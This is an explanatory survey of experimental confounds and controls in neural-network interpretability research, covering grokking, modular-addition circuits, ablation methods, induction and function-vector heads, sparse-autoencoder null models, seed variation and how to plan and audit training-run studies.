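| Tanh | 3 of 5, mean delay 242,667 | 2 of 5, mean delay 188,000 |

GELU was the worst choice in one column and the best in the other. Manir and Rupa attribute the difference to weaker weight decay, but the learning rate and width also changed.

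The first GELU result also undermines their claim about depth. They report that two-layer MLPs usually grok, four-layer ones never do, and eight-layer ones recover with the help of skip connections. The four-layer failures all came from the left-hand column's settings, where the networks never fitted their training data. With the other column's settings, four-layer networks succeeded every time. The eight-layer networks also had twice the width, layer normalisation and gradient clipping, so their recovery can't show which change helped.

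Weight decay had a large effect on both architectures, but only the MLP had the narrow workable range that the paper describes. Doubling the MLP's best weight decay value stopped it from memorising. The transformer succeeded on all three seeds at every value from 0.1 to 5.0, the highest tested.

### When the control for laziness changes the optimiser

A "lazy" network fits its data with very small changes to its weights and features. To vary laziness, Kumar and colleagues (2023) multiplied the network's output by a constant α, called the readout scale. A larger α lets a small change in the weights produce a large change in the output.

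With squared error and plain SGD, the gradient grows roughly as α². One factor of α comes from the multiplier and the other from the larger error. Dividing the learning rate by α² therefore keeps the weight updates about the same size, so only the laziness changes.

Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026), in *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*, found that this correction causes a confound under AdamW. AdamW divides the average gradient *m* by the square root of the average squared gradient *v*, so α cancels:

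update ≈ η × α*m* / √(α²*v*) = η × *m* / √*v*.

The updates were already comparable, and dividing η by α² makes them unequal. The decay at each step changes too, because it is usually proportional to the learning rate:

| Readout scale α | Learning rate after the correction | Update size | Weight decay per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.004 | × 4 | × 4 |
| 1 | 0.001 | × 1 | × 1 |
| 2 | 0.00025 | × ¼ | × ¼ |

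Networks with a larger α grokked later with the correction, as the lazy-to-rich account predicts, but sooner when the learning rate was fixed at 0.001. The slower grokking in the first experiment therefore came from smaller updates and weaker decay.

Fixing the learning rate doesn't isolate laziness either. In a network that outputs probabilities, doubling α doubles every logit and makes the predictions more confident. Singh, Misra and Orvieto attribute the reversed trend to this effect. They also saw the network's features change throughout training, which is hard to reconcile with a long lazy phase. This line of evidence therefore no longer supports the lazy-to-rich account for transformers trained with AdamW. The original experiments with SGD and squared error are unaffected, because the correction works there.

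### The circuit for modular addition

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a one-layer transformer of width 128 adds *a* and *b* modulo 113. It treats numbers as positions on a circle:

1. The embedding turns *a* into cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), and does the same for *b*. Here *w* = 2π*k*/113, and the whole number *k* is the frequency.
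2. The attention and MLP layers combine these using identities such as cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*).
3. The output layer gives each candidate answer *c* the score cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is highest when *c* is correct.

With one frequency, the correct answer scores 1 and the closest wrong answers score 0.998. The network adds the scores from five frequencies, and a wrong answer that scores high at one of them usually scores low at others. Removing these five frequencies reduced accuracy to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved performance.

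This circuit grew gradually during the long plateau in test accuracy. The sudden improvement came later, as weight decay removed what the network had memorised. Nanda and colleagues analysed one network in detail and found broadly consistent results with other network depths, moduli and fractions of the data used for training.

#### Clock and pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, argued that a small change in architecture produces a different algorithm. They called the method above the "clock", because it adds angles. In a network whose attention weights were fixed and equal, they found a "pizza" method, which averages the two positions and works out which slice of the circle the midpoint falls in. Its score is

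|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)).

The first factor is close to zero when *a* and *b* are on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is then near the centre. The pizza network's confidence did depend strongly on the distance between *a* and *b*, much more than the clock network's did. Networks switched sharply between the two types as the researchers varied width and attention strength.

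Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute the distinction between clock and pizza networks in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, a much larger retest. They trained 703 networks of each architecture and compared the inputs to their MLP units. The two supposed types arranged these inputs in almost the same way, in the disc shape that pizza predicts, as did the example networks Zhong and colleagues had released. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) likewise finds one approximate method in both types.

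The retest used different learning rates and weight decays for the two architectures. That would be a serious problem if it had found a difference between them. It matters less because the retest found them nearly identical, and the settings would have had to cancel a real difference to produce that result. The measured contrast in how the outputs depend on distance still holds, but it no longer supports the inference that the architectures learn two unrelated algorithms.

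#### The missing circle at 12,000 parameters

Periodic embeddings have appeared in many other networks. Manir and Rupa found them in a transformer and two MLPs, and Singh, Misra and Orvieto found them regardless of where they placed layer normalisation. But Ootani did not find the expected circle in the 11,856-parameter model. Across 42 networks for each of two moduli, test accuracy had almost no relation to how strongly the digit embeddings concentrated on one frequency.

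The networks that generalised did have more periodic outputs. As Ootani points out, this is partly true by definition, because the correct answers to modular addition are periodic.

The retest used both a smaller model, of width 16, and a different task, so either could explain the missing circle. Modulo 113 there are 56 frequencies, so using only five is a distinctive pattern. There are only five frequencies modulo 10 and three modulo 7. Moreover, 5 of 42 networks generalised modulo 10 and 39 of 42 modulo 7, and such lopsided outcomes make any relation with accuracy harder to detect. Training networks of width 16 and width 128 on both a small and a large modulus would separate the effect of the model's size from that of the task.

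## Testing claims about a trained model's internals

Researchers also test claims about how a trained network works by disabling parts of it. The account of modular addition, for example, rests partly on removing frequencies from a trained transformer and measuring how much worse it performs. A component ablation like this avoids the usual confounds of retraining, because the intact and damaged networks share their data, tuning, seed and all their other weights. It has different confounds, because whatever replaces the disabled part can do damage of its own, and the choice of which parts to disable or how to score the result can produce an effect by itself.

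### Zero, mean and resample ablation

An attention head adds a vector to the residual stream at each token. To ablate the head, researchers replace that vector and let the rest of the network run as usual. There are three common replacements:

| Method | Replacement for the head's output | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zeros | Nothing from the head |
| Mean ablation | Its average over a set of reference prompts | Whatever the head outputs on all of those prompts |
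| Resample ablation | Its output on another prompt, chosen at random | A normal output, but for the wrong prompt |

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish between deletion, in which an ablation removes information about the current prompt, and spoofing, in which it inserts false information. Spoofing can make later layers process the prompt as if it were a different one, or push them into states that never occurred in training, where their behaviour is unpredictable.

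An invented example shows how much this can matter. A head outputs 6 when the right answer is A and 4 when it is B, and both answers are equally common. A later layer subtracts 5 and uses the result as the log-odds of A.

| | Log-odds of A | Average loss | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | +1 for A, −1 for B | 0.31 | |
| Mean ablation | Always 0 | 0.69 | 0.38 |
| Resample ablation | +1 or −1 at random | 0.81 | 0.50 |
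| Zero ablation | Always −5 | 2.51 | 2.19 |

All three methods delete the same information, and accuracy falls from 100% to 50% each time. After mean ablation the network gives the possible answers roughly equal probability, but after zero ablation it gives B almost all of the probability, because the later layer was trained on values near 5, not 0. Only 0.38 of the 2.19 comes from losing the head's information.

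Li and Janson found a similar imbalance in GPT-2 small. In their task, Mary and John go to a store, Mary gives something away, and the model has to name John as the recipient. For each attention head and MLP, they searched for the constant replacement that did the least damage. Any constant deletes all the component's information about the prompt, so damage beyond this minimum must come from spoofing. For the median component, the minimum was 11% of the damage from zero ablation, 18% of the damage from resampling and 33% of the damage from mean ablation.

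The ablation method also affects which components look important. As a reference, Li and Janson replaced each component's output with its output on the same prompt with different names, which changes little besides the information the task needs. The ranking from zero ablation had a correlation of 0.59 with the reference ranking, compared with 0.83 for the other two common methods and 0.91 for the best constant. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) also reports that circuits found with zero ablation need more components to keep performing well.

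The result of mean ablation depends on the reference prompts used to compute the average. If they all pose the same task, the average can still contain information that later layers can use to identify the task, and a head that supplies this information will look unimportant. Averaging over many tasks removes more of this information.

### Removing the wrong numbers

A head ablation can also fail because of where the code applies it. Each head in GPT-2 small produces 64 numbers per token. A layer joins the outputs of its 12 heads into a list of 768 numbers, then multiplies the list by an output matrix, which mixes the heads together. An ablation that zeroes a head's 64 numbers before this multiplication removes that head, but zeroing a block of 64 afterwards removes a small part of every head's contribution.

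Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found the second version in an existing program and compared it with the correct one. Across the model's 144 heads, the two sets of effects had a correlation of 0.057. The two versions had none of their five most important heads in common.

A short test can catch this mistake. Huang's code checks that the ablation changes only the intended 64 inputs to the output matrix and that switching it off restores the original output exactly.

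### Four controls for a head ablation

With the code corrected, Huang tested which heads matter for copying, and the study shows what four controls add. Each prompt lists four common words, then repeats the first three, and the model must supply the fourth.

A measure of an ablation's effect needs room to change. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying prompts right. Its average log-probability for the correct word was −0.83 nats, or a probability of about 44%. An ablation could reduce that to 30% without changing the top answer, and accuracy would stay the same. On addition problems the model scored 0%, so accuracy could not fall. Huang therefore measured the log-probability of the correct answer, which can change in both cases.

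**Separate data for choosing and testing heads.** In a noisy measurement, the top-ranked heads rank highly partly by chance. If none of the 144 heads mattered and each estimate had random error with a standard deviation of 0.05 nats, the top five estimates would still average about 0.11 nats. Huang chose five heads on half of the 200 prompts and measured their effects on the other half. The ranking of all the heads was almost the same in both halves (correlation 0.974), so chance had little effect on it.

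**Random heads.** Removing an arbitrary head can also lower the score, and some layers may be fragile whichever of their heads is missing. Huang compared the five chosen heads with 1,000 random sets of five, and with 1,000 sets drawn from the other heads in the same layers:

| Heads, removed one at a time | Average fall in log-probability, nats | Middle 90% of sets |
|---|---|---|
| Five chosen heads | 0.412 | |
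| Random heads | 0.029 | −0.033 to 0.113 |
| Other heads in the same layers | 0.051 | 0.001 to 0.098 |

No random set matched the chosen heads. Counting the chosen set among the possibilities gives *p* = 1/1,001, or about 0.001.

An off-target task, here addition, can check whether the chosen heads matter for everything the model does. Removing them lowered the log-probability of correct sums by about 0.273 nats, so only 0.139 of the 0.412-nat drop on copying was specific to copying. Random sets of heads reached that much specificity fairly often (*p* = 0.078). In a larger, preplanned repetition with 500 examples, the specific part shrank to 0.056 nats (*p* = 0.274). The same test did find specificity in DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of the model (*p* = 0.001).

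Huang concludes that the five heads have a real, repeatable effect on copying in GPT-2 small, but not that they are specialised for it. Three of the five are in the first layer, where an ordinary transformer can't form an induction head. They may prepare information for induction heads, or later layers may depend on their usual output. Huang used only zero ablation, which can't distinguish between these explanations. Mean ablation would be a natural next test.

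A second off-target task that the model performs well would also make the comparison easier to interpret. The model already assigns very low probability to the answers in the current task, with an average log-probability of −7.44, and a fall of 0.27 nats may mean something different for them than for words it usually gets right.

### Knocking out induction heads in large models

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, applied several of these controls to Llama-3-8B, which has 1,024 heads, and to the larger InternLM2-20B. Using random token sequences repeated several times, they scored each head by how much it attended to the token that had followed an earlier copy of the current token. They then ablated the top 1% or 3% of heads by replacing their outputs with averages over ordinary English text. For comparison,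 they ablated the same number of randomly chosen heads in each layer.

The test prompts gave labelled examples of a pattern, such as four letters that repeat (X H X H) or a fruit followed by an animal, and asked for the label of a new case. Guessing is right half the time. These are some of the accuracies for Llama-3-8B:

| | Repeated letters, 5 examples | Repeated letters, 10 examples | Word pairs, 10 examples |
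|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 67.3% | 91.3% | 99.4% |
| Top 1% of induction heads removed | 61.9% | 59.7% | 96.2% |
| 1% random heads removed | 64.9% | 85.9% | 99.3% |
| Top 3% of induction heads removed | 50.0% | 51.5% | 69.4% |
| 3% random heads removed | 62.6% | 79.7% | 98.3% |
| Top 3% kept, induction pattern blocked | 53.2% | 58.7% | 82.2% |

Removing random heads was a necessary control. With ten examples of repeated letters, removing the induction heads lowered the score by 40 points, but removing a random 3% of heads lowered it by 11.6. Only about 28 of the 40 points can therefore be attributed to what distinguishes induction heads from other heads.

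Chance level also limits what the table can show. Removing the top 3% lowered accuracy to about 50%, or chance, with both five and ten examples. The drop was 17 points with five examples and 40 with ten because the intact model was only about 17 points above chance with five. The larger drop with ten therefore doesn't show that induction heads matter more in longer prompts.

The last row comes from a narrower intervention, attention knockout. Crosbie and Shutova kept the heads but stopped each token from attending to tokens that had followed similar ones earlier in the prompt. This caused 82% as much damage as the full ablation on the ten-example letter task and 57% as much on the word pairs. Much of the heads' contribution therefore depends on the induction pattern, though on word pairs a good deal comes from something else the heads do.

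On standard language tasks, removing induction heads lowered accuracy with examples in the prompt to close to the accuracy without examples. This is some evidence that the effect was specific, because the models mainly lost the benefit of the examples.

### Separating induction heads from function-vector heads

Some of the heads that Crosbie and Shutova removed may also have been function-vector heads, which output a summary of the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate. To find these heads, researchers shuffle the answers in the examples so that the prompt no longer shows the task. They then replace one head's output with its average over unshuffled prompts for that task, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises.

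In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) scored the heads of 12 language models, from 70 million to 7 billion parameters, both as induction heads and as function-vector heads. The top 2% of heads for each role did not overlap in seven of the models and overlapped by 5–15% in the rest. But in most models, the typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than 90–95% of all heads. Ablating heads in order of their induction scores therefore also removes heads that carry function vectors.

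To separate the roles, Yin and Steinhardt left the top 2% of function-vector heads intact while ablating induction heads, and did the reverse for function-vector heads. They used 26 tasks to identify function-vector heads and 19 others to measure the effects of ablation:

| Heads removed | Accuracy with ten examples in the prompt |
|---|---|
| Induction heads, with no exclusion | Falls more than with random heads |
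| Induction heads, sparing the top function-vector heads | About the same as random heads in models above 1 billion parameters |
| Function-vector heads, sparing the top induction heads | Still falls substantially |

The second row weakens the claim that induction heads drive learning from examples in large models. It doesn't show that induction is irrelevant, because the exclusion spares the heads that act as both induction and function-vector heads. If those heads matter most, this experiment can't show which role is responsible. A more direct test would block only the induction pattern inside them, as Crosbie and Shutova did for whole groups of heads. The third row is easier to interpret, because function-vector heads mattered even when the top induction heads were intact.

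Model size and the choice of measure also help explain why earlier studies gave induction heads more credit. In the 70-million-parameter model, the two types of head had similar effects on accuracy. The other common measure of in-context learning is the fall in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced this fall more than removing function-vector heads did.

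This measure can rise when a model gets worse, just as it can fall when a model improves. Suppose the loss is 4.0 at the 50th token and 3.6 at the 500th, so the score is 0.4. If an ablation raises the losses to 4.5 and 3.9, both predictions are worse, but the score rises to 0.6. Olsson and colleagues saw the score rise when they ablated most heads other than induction heads. They suggest that context can help with more tokens once the model's ordinary predictions are worse.

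A component ablation also can't show what a head contributed earlier in training. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads began as induction heads, but the reverse never happened. They speculate that induction helps the network learn function vectors. If so, preventing induction heads from forming could do far more harm than removing them after training, and only a training ablation would reveal the difference.

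In October 2026, Kapl and colleagues used the same exclusions on three language models with the computing depth of a 36-layer, 3-billion-parameter transformer. One was an ordinary transformer, another started with four layers and grew by duplicating blocks of layers, and the third passed each token twice through a shared block. In all three, removing function-vector heads reduced performance with examples more than removing induction heads did, while removing induction heads had the larger effect in reducing the token-loss score.

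But when the researchers removed a larger share of the induction heads, both measures fell more in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one. The role of induction heads seems to depend on how a network gets its depth. The main comparison has one trained model of each design, so variation between seeds could account for some of the difference.

### Null models for sparse autoencoders

Heads are convenient units to remove, but a single head can have several roles. Sparse autoencoders look for smaller units. They approximate an activation vector *x*, such as the residual stream at one token, as

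*x* ≈ *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *z*ₘ*d*ₘ + *b*,

where each *d* is a direction that stands for a candidate feature, each *z* measures how active the feature is, and *b* is a constant. An encoder calculates the *z* values, and training keeps nearly all of them at zero for any one token. Researchers then ask a language model to describe the text that activates a feature, and test whether the description predicts where else the feature will be active.

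To test whether an autoencoder's good score reflects something the network learned, researchers can compare it with the score on a null model, in which the claimed effect should be absent. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia models and on copies with random weights. In many settings, especially in the larger models, the two sets of features had similar scores for interpretability and for reconstructing activations.

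The interpretability scores fell to near chance in a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, so they weren't meaningless. In a network with ordinary embeddings and random weights, the same token still starts from the same vector. If that vector is a sparse combination of features, *x* = *Dz*, multiplying it by a random matrix *W* gives (*WD*)*z*, which has the same sparse *z* but new feature directions. An autoencoder can therefore find an easily described feature for a particular token even if the network has learned nothing.

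As a null model, random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones gave scores closer to the trained model's than Pythia's actual starting weights did, probably because training changes the size of the weights. A null model is confounded if it differs from the trained model in weight size as well as in learning.

#### Random directions inside the autoencoder

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the autoencoder instead of the language model. They used activations from Gemma-2-2B and fixed either the feature directions or the encoder's weights at random values. In a looser version, the directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

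| | Fully trained | Directions near random start | Directions fixed | Encoder weights fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Score for editing one fact without changing others | 0.72–0.74 | Up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

The loose version also came close on interpretability, at 0.88 against 0.90. An autoencoder with fixed random directions matched the fully trained one, at 0.70, on a test of whether a single feature can identify a concept such as sentiment. Guessing gives 0.50. The test picks the best of about 74,000 features, enough that some will track the concept by chance.

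However, the loose version is a baseline that can still learn a lot. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees, so one that starts at right angles to a real feature can end with a similarity of 0.6 to it. Two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The strictly fixed versions are better null models, and they did clearly worse on reconstruction and editing.

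Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, so they could check which ones an autoencoder recovered. When some features were much more common than others, three of four autoencoder designs reconstructed about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth recovered 43%. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features, even when such features exist.

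#### What the null results leave standing

These experiments show that a high average score is weaker evidence of learned features than it seemed. They don't show that features from trained models are meaningless, and neither group claims they do. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders and explicitly say it is not a verdict on the method.

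Some evidence also favours the method. Heap and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which trained and random networks did differ, including work by Bricken and colleagues (2023) on one-layer transformers and by Karvonen and colleagues (2024) on models trained on chess games. They also found that features in later layers of trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, while those in random models mostly responded to only one or a few. The average interpretability score did not reflect this difference because a feature for a single word is very easy to describe.

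A defender of autoencoders can also argue that a random network computes something and that the autoencoder describes it correctly. On this view, the mistake is to assume that everything the autoencoder finds was learned. Both sides can accept the same practical test, which is whether a feature or score from the trained model clearly beats its counterpart from a suitable random baseline.

### Do retrained networks use the same parts?

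Passing all these controls establishes a claim about only one network. Training with another seed may produce a network that behaves identically but works differently inside. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists instability across seeds as a known failure mode of sparse autoencoders.

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes that researchers specify which aspect of a finding they expect to recur:

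| Aspect | Example of a claim about several networks |
|---|---|
| Function | Each has heads that do this job |
| Development | The heads appear at the same point in training |
| Position | They are in the same layer, or at the same relative depth |
| Relation | They work with the same kinds of other heads |
| Configuration | They occupy the same region of weight space |

Trott examined when and where previous-token heads (heads that attend to the previous token) form, using nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes. The heads consistently appeared at around 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens, but their location varied more. In the 14-million-parameter model, for example, the strongest ones formed in layer 3 with some seeds and layer 4 with others. A finding such as "layer 3 contains the previous-token head" would therefore often be false for a model retrained with a different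 seed, while a finding about when the heads appear would usually still be true.

The curves of attention over training had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same model size and 0.95 between model sizes. These figures may overstate the agreement, because any two curves that start low, rise once and level off will be highly correlated. The time of onset is more informative, and it was slightly earlier in larger models. Trott identified the heads only by their attention patterns and did not ablate them, so the results don't show that the heads have the same effect in every network.

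#### Same behaviour, different component effects

In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) compared ablation effects across seeds in two-layer networks with 104,448 parameters, trained to track nested brackets of three types. Four retrained copies shared the original network's input and output weights, which made their internal parts easier to compare, and they behaved almost identically to the original.

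McCann matched the heads and MLPs of each copy with those of the original, then measured the damage from replacing each of the ten components with its mean output. If the networks worked the same way, the damage in the original should have predicted the damage in the copies. The correlations were 0.52 to 0.69, below the threshold of 0.99 that McCann had set in advance.

These figures are rough because there are only ten components. A correlation of 0.69 has a 95% interval of about 0.1 to 0.9, which still excludes the threshold. A few components also strongly affect the result, since removing one head from the original raised its loss by 23, while removing either of two others had almost no effect. Poor matching between components could also lower the correlations. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that component effects don't transfer exactly, but only a loose estimate of how much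 they differ.

#### Features that recur after a rotation

Autoencoders transferred even worse at first. When McCann applied one trained on the original network to a copy, its reconstructions were less accurate than simply predicting the average activation. Nothing in training forces two networks to use the same directions for the same information, so McCann looked for a single rotation *R* that brought the copy's activations *A*′ as close as possible to the original's *A*:

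*R* = the rotation that minimises ‖*A*′*R* − *A*‖.

After this rotation, the original autoencoder explained 98–99% of the variance in the copies. The same procedure gave 85–99% on nine seeds of Pythia-70m. McCann concludes that networks with different seeds compute the same function in rotated coordinates.

A null model in the same study weakens this conclusion. In the small network, the autoencoder also explained 94–98% of the variance in random noise with the same mean and covariance as real activations. Matching the covariance may therefore account for most of the recovery, whether or not the networks share individual features.

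A better test is whether a feature is active on the same tokens in both networks. In Pythia-70m, rotation raised the average correlation between a feature's activity in the two networks from almost zero to between 0.25 and 0.44, depending on the layer. Some features seem to recur, but many don't have a close counterpart.

#### When agreement across seeds matters

Trott considers the objection that interpretability researchers may only want to understand one particular model, and accepts that generalisation would not be a concern in that case. Someone checking a deployed model for a dangerous mechanism doesn't need to know whether a retrained copy would have it. But a claim that transformers solve a task in a certain way also covers networks that nobody has trained yet.

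Another objection is that two circuits count as the same if they share a function. Trott agrees that function is probably the only strictly necessary criterion, but argues that a match in timing or position strengthens the case that they are the same, and that a mismatch is also informative.

Trott also acknowledges that most language models are available with only one seed, which makes such comparisons impossible. But a researcher can retrain a toy model ten times, identify the relevant head in each copy by what it does instead of by its number, and report how often removing it has the claimed effect.

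## A complete study plan, and how to audit a published one

Suppose a researcher wants to explain the 38-point gap between models A and B and has enough compute for 120 short training runs. The researcher could learn more by splitting the runs into four stages and using the results of each stage to choose the runs for the next. Training 60 copies of each model would measure the gap very precisely but wouldn't explain it.

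### A plan for 120 runs

The researcher starts by listing every difference between A and B. They differ in number of classes, width and head count, and the MLP's hidden size doubles with the width, from 256 to 512. Each class is also 16 times rarer in B's data, and the best learning rate may differ.

Two choices deal with some of these differences without extra runs. Setting the attention size independently keeps every head at 16 dimensions. Keeping the learning rate constant after a short warm-up makes each checkpoint equivalent to the end of a shorter run. If every network trains on a million queries, one with 100 classes reaches 625 exposures per class after 62,500 queries, and one with 1,600 classes reaches the same number at the end. The saved curves therefore allow comparisons at equal total training and at equal exposures per class.

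| Stage | Runs | How the researcher uses them | Smallest effect they can reliably detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 32 | A and B at 5 learning rates with 2 seeds, then 6 new seeds each at the best rate | 10 points |
| Screen | 16 | 6 factors, one seed per combination | 8 points |
| Crossing | 48 | 8 cells, each with 3 learning rates and then 3 new seeds | 7 points |
| Confirmation | 24 | New seeds in the cells that the claim is about | 7 points |

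The last column assumes that scores have a standard deviation of 6 points across seeds. If the pilot shows 12 points, every figure in that column doubles, and the researcher should cross fewer factors and run more seeds.

Before the pilot, the researcher writes down how to measure the outcome and what to do with failed runs. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists choices that researchers can adjust after seeing results, including how to define the outcome, which runs to exclude, how to average and whether to mention pilot studies. The list is for experiments on language-model agents, but toy-model experiments involve the same choices. The plan could define the outcome as in-context learning (ICL) accuracy at the last step on a fixed set of prompts, count a run that diverges as a failure, and say that the researcher will report the pilot.

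The pilot's new seeds measure both the noise and the gap after tuning. If the gap has vanished, tuning explains the original gap, and 88 runs are left for another question. If accuracy is still rising at the end, the runs are too short, and doubling their length halves how many fit in the budget. If the scores fall into two clusters, the success rate becomes the outcome. Comparing success rates takes so many seeds that the remaining runs would cover little more than one comparison.

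The screen varies classes, width, head count, MLP size, weight decay and learning rate, with A's best learning rate as one level and B's as the other. Sixteen runs are enough for a resolution IV design. The researcher decides in advance to keep any factor with an effect of at least 6 points, or two standard errors, and to follow up any interaction that large. The rule is lenient because a factor that passes by chance only takes a place in the next stage, while one dropped by mistake isn't tested again.

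The screen can still give a wrong result when an ability needs several ingredients at once. Suppose the researcher sets the MLP's level in each run by multiplying the signs for classes, width and heads. If the ability needs all three, MLP size will appear to matter as much as each of them, even if it has no effect. Finding several effects of equal size is therefore a reason to change the plan. The 48 crossing runs could then cover all 16 combinations of the four factors with three seeds each, although this would leave no runs for tuning each cell.

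Otherwise, the crossing uses the three factors that mattered most and holds the rest fixed. Testing three learning rates with one seed each may lead to a slightly wrong choice, but it should expose a very bad rate. The new seeds prevent a lucky pick from inflating the score. If nearly every cell scores close to 50% or 100%, the researcher needs to change the task's difficulty before going further.

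Before the last 24 runs, the researcher writes down the claim to test and the result that would count against it. The researcher then runs 12 seeds in each of two cells to test one difference, or 6 in each of four cells to test an interaction. New seeds don't protect against quirks in the code. *The Implementation Lottery* (2026) points out that automated researchers often promote an idea because one program scored well, although other programs that fit the same description might not. A colleague could write a second version of the code from the description, to be used for half the runs in every cell.

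### What each outcome would justify

| Result | Strongest sentence it justifies |
|---|---|
| The average gap is zero once each model uses its own best learning rate | "After tuning, any difference between A and B was smaller than about 8 points." |
| Networks with 100 classes do well after 62,500 queries and then decline | "Networks trained on few classes learned in context and later lost the ability." |
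| More classes help about equally at both widths and both head counts | "At a fixed training length, more and rarer classes improved ICL in all four designs." |
| More classes help by 30 points with 8 heads and by 3 with 4 heads | "The benefit of more and rarer classes was much larger with eight heads than with four." |
| The estimated effect of width in the crossing is 1.5 points | "The average effect of width was between about −4 and +7 points." |
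| An effect in the crossing is missing from the confirmation runs | "An effect in our exploratory runs did not recur with new seeds." |

The phrase "more and rarer" is necessary because, at a fixed training length, the experiment can't separate the effect of the number of classes from the effect of their rarity. None of the sentences is about transformers in general.

Some recent papers state such limits clearly. *Distributed Lag Neural Additive Models* (2026) removes parts of a model one at a time and notes that these tests "do not support factorial attribution of independent effects". *L20-Edu-135M* (2026), a study of a 135-million-parameter language model, acknowledges that it can't separate the effects of its training changes from noise because it ran each one only once. It also warns that one reported score is probably too high, because the study used the same six tasks to choose a setting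 and to evaluate it.

### Auditing a published comparison

A reader can apply the same reasoning to a finished study:

1. List every difference between the compared conditions, including those that follow from another, such as MLP size from width.
2. Find what the researchers held fixed. "Matched" may mean equal steps, parameters or examples, and matching one often makes another unequal.
3. Count the independent training runs. Extra prompts or checkpoints from the same network don't add to the number.
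4. Check how the researchers chose the settings and stopping point for each condition, and whether they used the same data to choose and to report.
5. Write down the explanations that remain, and name the cheapest run that would give a different result under each.

Here is an invented abstract to audit:

> Repetition in training data produces induction heads. We trained a four-layer transformer with a 512-token context on text with many repeated phrases, and a two-layer baseline with a 128-token context on text with few. Both have eight heads per layer and use the learning rate that worked best for our model. We stopped each at its lowest validation loss. Our model completes 91% of 5,000 copying prompts and the baseline 58% (p < 0.001). Removing our model's three strongest induction heads lowers its score to 60%, confirming that repetition works through these heads.

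The two models differ in repetition, depth and context length. Greater depth also adds parameters, and a longer context contains more repeats even when the text is the same. The researchers held the head count, learning rate and test fixed, but the abstract doesn't give the width or the amount of training.

There are only two independent runs. With 5,000 prompts, the 33-point difference has a standard error of 0.8 points, so these two networks certainly differ, but the *p*-value can't show whether two newly trained networks would also differ. The learning rate favours the four-layer model, and stopping at the lowest validation loss may have ended the baseline's training before it learned to copy.

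The head-removal experiment doesn't include a comparison with removing random heads. Even with that control, it could show only that these heads matter for copying in this network, not that repetition produced them.

The most useful extra run would train the four-layer model on the text with few repeats, for the same number of steps. A score near 91% would suggest that the model doesn't need the extra repetition, and one near 58% would suggest that repetition matters, at least in this design. Training the two-layer baseline on repetitive text would take less compute, but a low score could come from its depth, its context length or an unsuitable learning rate. Either result would need a few more seeds. For now, the abstract supports only the claim that one four-layer network trained on repetitive text copied better than one two-layer network trained on other text.

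Even a full factorial design needs an audit. *Geometric priors for single-patch neural Calabi–Yau metrics on the quintic* (2026) crosses four network designs, four learning rates and six frequency settings, for 96 runs, to model a shape that string theorists study. Two of the designs used batches of 20,000 points and the other two used batches of 2,000. With 100,000 training points and 200 passes through the data, the first two received 1,000 updates and the others 10,000. Comparisons within each pair avoid this problem, but comparisons between the pairs mix the effect of design with those of batch size and number of updates. Retraining one of the large-batch designs with batches of 2,000 would show how much the difference in batch size and updates matters. The study also has only one run for each combination of settings.

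### AI agents as designers and auditors

AI agents now do some of this work. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM design high-quality experiments?*, gave seven language models the methods, but not the experiments, from 300 machine-learning papers and asked for complete experimental plans. The average score was 14.8 out of 30. Average scores for the ablation part ranged from 2.4 to 4.0 out of 5. On this part, a plan gets 0 if it confounds its variables or omits the key components, and 3 if it identifies all the key components with only minor gaps.

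Web search didn't significantly change the total for five of the seven models. GPT-5.2 did worse with it, and its ablation score fell from 3.6 to 2.9.

These scores are an imperfect measure of good design. GPT-5.2 graded all the plans, including its own. Its ablation grades agreed well with a human expert's on 60 plans (a weighted kappa of 0.80), but Liu and colleagues had revised the grading instructions until the two agreed, so agreement on new plans may be lower. The rubric rewards changing one variable at a time, which avoids confounding but misses interactions. All seven models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

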